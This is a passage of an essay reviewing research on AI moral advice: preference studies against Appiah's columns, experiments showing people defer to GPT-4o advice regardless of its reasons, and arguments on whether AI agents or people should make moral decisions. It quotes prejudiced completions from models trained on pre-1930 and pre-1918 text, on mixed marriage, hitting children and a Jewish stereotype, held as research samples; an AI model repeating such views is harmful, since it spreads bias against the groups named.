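*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) made a similar comparison using GPT-4 and 20 of Appiah's columns. All 20 appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorized Appiah's answers. The readers included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of an online panel. None of them knew which advice was GPT-4's and which was Appiah's. When asked to choose the more useful of two answers,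 readers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them did this task, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 people about the same dilemmas in one of three ways.

| What people saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

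Meincke and colleagues conclude that people resist AI advice less once they see how good it is. That may be true, but the groups also answered different questions. The people who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone could prefer to ask a person and still admit that the AI gave the better answer.

People can rate a model's moral answers highly for reasons other than the quality of its moral judgment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to writing style. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American, for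 *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that a hurried reader might reject an answer that the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, had thought about long and earnestly.

These ratings also apply to finished answers, so they can't show whether GPT-4o would have changed its advice if a morally relevant fact had been different. They don't show what the reader learned either. Eleanor, who took Mary's word that eating meat is wrong, might have given Mary's advice full marks without knowing whether eating fish is wrong too.

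### Do people weigh the reasons they get?

Landes and colleagues tested whether people change their minds because of the reasons in AI advice. In one of their dilemmas, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences for keeping the promise and four for selling online. In its case for selling online, it mentioned what an extra $100 could pay for and wrote that the uncle would probably understand.

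In the first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas. Some read selfish advice on each one and others read altruistic advice, and they believed it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Selfish advice moved answers about 13 points towards the selfish choice, compared with altruistic advice. The supposed author did not significantly change this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

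The second study made the adviser's quality much more obvious. In it, 490 people judged a dilemma and then chatted with "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. The researchers told it to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then received sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and judged it again. People who had seen the useless advice rated AdviceAI far lower, but the final advice influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else.

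So the adviser's reputation mattered little. That would be good news if people were weighing the reasons, which the third study tested. AdviceAI recommended the selfish choice to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. When it gave no reasons, it restated the dilemma to fill the space. Its absurd reasons were that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

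| What came with the recommendation | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points towards the selfish choice |
| No reasons | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from it |

(Landes and colleagues give a combined change of 8.4 points for the first two groups. The "about 10" follows if those groups were the same size.)

Landes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between advice with good reasons and advice with none. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. Krügel and colleagues (2026), using a single life-and-death dilemma, also found that adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

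Deference probably explains much of what happened, but some people may have reconsidered the choice. The restated dilemma mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to break the promise, and they may have given the money more weight, as they might after a friend said "Are you sure?" The effect was also small. Even after the selfish advice, the average answer in the first two groups was on the altruistic side of the scale.

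The results are still evidence against the idea that a model's understanding hardly matters if it only offers reasons. That idea assumes that users examine the reasons, but many seem to treat advice with reasons as a verdict, and the quality of that verdict depends on the model. Users' own reports won't reveal this lack of scrutiny, because those who got good reasons said the advice made them rethink more than those who got none did.

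### A model that has read nothing since 1930

If most readers share a moral mistake, they will give high ratings to advice that repeats it. A model that learns from what people have written may repeat it too. Owain Evans compared a model's quick answers to a weighted vote among its sources. Such a vote is less accurate than a single source when the sources are usually wrong, as most writers in many periods were about slavery or the rights of women. If 101 independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

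Researchers can now test this worry, because several groups have trained models only on old text. The largest model discussed in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930. The researchers had it complete sentences with a verdict and a reason. Talkie completed "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is" with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." It also described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable, because this "prevents him from doing worse".

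Talkie supplied reasons as readily as verdicts. A reader in 1930 who shared its prejudices could have found its advice thoughtful and well argued.

Models in other languages show the same pattern. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model trained on no text from after 1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned from text written before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and another invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt invited prejudice. A neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", led to a birth notice.

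We can't learn from these models what most people believed at the time, because they were trained on whatever people wrote down and libraries kept. Yakura and colleagues also chose one answer per question from many samples, although they favored the position that appeared most often in Talkie's answers. Modern ideas can also leak in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note that Talkie can name the American president in 1936, and that its later training used feedback from a modern AI. But such leaks should make a model's morals more modern, so they can't explain its verdict on mixed marriages.

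### Reformers wrote things down too

However, old libraries also contain the reformers' arguments. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, and Parliament debated the slave trade for years before abolishing it in 1807. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of text, ending in 1913, for their own model. Parliamentary debates make up about 0.4% of that text and political pamphlets less than 0.01%, but nearly all the rest is library books, which may include books by reformers.

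A model that has learned these arguments could also extend them. Reformers often worked this way. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls took the American Declaration of Independence and changed "all men are created equal" to "all men and women are created equal". The reformers started from a principle their opponents shared and asked why it should apply only to men. A user could ask a model to do the same with any principle that people accept today.

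This reply shows that a model can go beyond the majority opinion in its training text. But someone has to ask it to extend accepted principles, and people who ask for ordinary advice will usually get an ordinary answer. Bad arguments can also extend accepted principles, as defenders of slavery did with respect for property. To prefer Wollstonecraft's argument to theirs, a model has to respond to how good an argument is rather than how often it appears, which requires some grasp of which features matter.

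Models like Talkie would be useful for testing whether a model responds to the quality of a moral argument. Researchers could give one a reformer's argument against a common view of its time and see whether its verdict changes, then give it an equally eloquent argument for something worse. If both arguments change its verdict, the model is merely easy to persuade, and if neither does, it is reciting the common view. The completion task in Yakura's experiment recorded Talkie's verdicts and reasons, but didn't test whether a better argument would change them.

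After training today's chatbots on internet text, developers train them further to give answers the developers consider good, so the chatbots don't simply repeat the majority opinion online. This further training can correct a common prejudice, but it also gives a few companies a lot of influence. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. The paper also warns that a model may pick up its users' moral leanings and strengthen them by repeating them back.

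When a company updates a popular model, millions of people may start getting different moral advice on the same day. If one newspaper columnist changes her mind, by contrast, readers can still turn to others who disagree. Moral reform has often begun with a few people who disagreed with almost everyone else, and there may be fewer such people if everyone consults the same model.

### Advisers that ask questions

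Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisers before chatbots became popular. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) arranges these proposals by how much of the thinking the machine would do.

At one extreme, a model would make the moral judgment in the user's place. Somebody must then decide whose morality it uses. An early medical program called MedEthEx learned from an ethicist who judged sample cases and rated how strongly each of four duties, such as respect for a patient's choices, applied to them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program needed a definite answer for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. It could only approximate the opinions of the ethicist who trained it.

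Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's adviser avoids this problem by taking its principles from the user. If you tell it that you care about animals and want to support local farmers, it might check far more information about farms than you have time to read, then tell you which eggs to buy. This would help someone who knows what she values but is too busy or biased to act on it consistently.

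Galatolo and colleagues object that such an adviser could become an echo chamber. A user with bad principles would become better at following them. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the adviser must refuse some principles, such as maximizing other people's suffering. But whoever chooses which principles it refuses is again deciding what is right for everyone. The user also still gets an answer without having to work it out.

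Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers therefore proposed a Socratic adviser, which uses questions to help users reach their own decision. In the laptop case, one question might be what you would think if your uncle had found a cheaper laptop and backed out. In the nurse's case, it might be what her patient was afraid would happen if his daughter knew. Galatolo and colleagues like the idea but complain that Lara and Deckers never say what kind of reasoning the adviser should follow.

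The third study by Landes and colleagues also supports the Socratic design. If users are persuaded mostly by the recommendation itself, an adviser that makes no recommendation gives them nothing to defer to, though they could still ask a chatbot that makes one. Asking good questions also requires understanding, because a fixed list would soon run out and the adviser has to see which fact the user has overlooked, as Julie did when her friend asked about the family reunion.

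A common objection to the more decisive advisers is that people will lose moral skills they don't practise. This is plausible, since people who always follow a satnav may never learn the streets. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes Sven Nyholm's more general point that it is easier to use AI to act as if one has some special intelligence than to become more intelligent. But the loss of moral skill is still mostly a prediction, and Landes and colleagues tested people in a single session, which can't show what years of advice would do. The effect presumably also depends on what the adviser replaces. People who used to think hard about moral problems could lose a lot, but advice might lead those who did whatever was easiest to start noticing other people's interests for the first time.

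For an ordinary personal decision, a model is most useful as a source of considerations and objections before the user has made up her mind. Asking for the best case on each side helps, because a model can argue persuasively for either, as GPT-4o did with the laptop. She could also ask which fact would change the answer, and if she can't see why that fact matters, she is probably deferring to the model.

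### Why Lazar wants agents that can judge

When a model only gives advice, the user can still make the decision. But an AI agent that books travel, negotiates prices or answers a hospital's email makes many small decisions that no user sees. Lazar argues that such agents need "normative competence", the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons.

His argument starts from the number of situations an agent can face. Each new tool or task combines with all the others, so nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. Even the rules people do write need interpreting. For example, it is unclear whether "Never reveal a patient's diagnosis to a relative" applies when the relative is also the patient's legal guardian. People could review every decision, but then the agent would save them very little work.

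Lazar also responds to people who would rather control agents from outside, with filters that block harmful actions. He argues that a filter needs moral judgment too, because it has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. And he thinks agents will need judgment to protect human skills, since they will have to decide when to help a person do something and when to do it for them.

Lazar admits that developers could avoid the problem by limiting what agents can do or where they can work. Snoswell and colleagues make a similar exception for an agent in an environment so restricted that its designers can foresee every moral conflict and settle it beforehand. A program that only schedules hospital cleaning might qualify. Lazar objects that such limits give up much of what makes agents valuable and will be harder to enforce as agents become more capable.

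### Why people might keep the decision anyway

Lazar's argument shows that agents need to recognize moral reasons, but not that they should have the final say. A junior doctor also needs good moral judgment, partly so that she knows when to call a senior colleague.

There are several reasons to leave serious decisions to people. One is the gap between understanding and behavior that Snoswell and colleagues describe: an agent could analyse a case perfectly and then not act on its analysis. Another is that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake wherever they are used. A hundred nurses who each misjudge 2% of cases will mostly misjudge different ones, and their colleagues may notice. But if a hundred hospitals use the same agent and it misjudges one kind of case, it will do so in all of them.

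When people disagree about what is right, a decision that affects them should come from someone they can question and, if necessary, remove. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats this as a question of political legitimacy, separate from whether the machine knows the right answer. This relates to Hills's view that we need reasons in order to justify ourselves to others. A daughter who learns that her father's illness was kept secret may want an explanation from a person who takes responsibility for that decision, even if a model could phrase it better.

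Even if people stay in charge, the agent needs some moral sensitivity to pick out which decisions to pass on to them. Suppose a hospital's agent handles 1,000 emails a day and 10 of them raise a real moral question. If it flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others, staff will have to read about 59 emails instead of 1,000, and they will not see one of the 10 that matter. A more sensitive agent would miss fewer but might flag so many that staff stopped reading them carefully. Landes's results suggest this is a real danger. If the agent attaches a recommendation to each flagged email, tired staff may approve whatever seems good enough.

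The hospital could also require the agent to hold any message it is unsure about until a person has read it. That works well when a delay does little harm and a mistake can't be undone, such as revealing a secret. But when the patient is unconscious and only his daughter knows his allergies, holding the message could kill him. An agent that can't decide that case must at least recognize that it is urgent and get a nurse at once.
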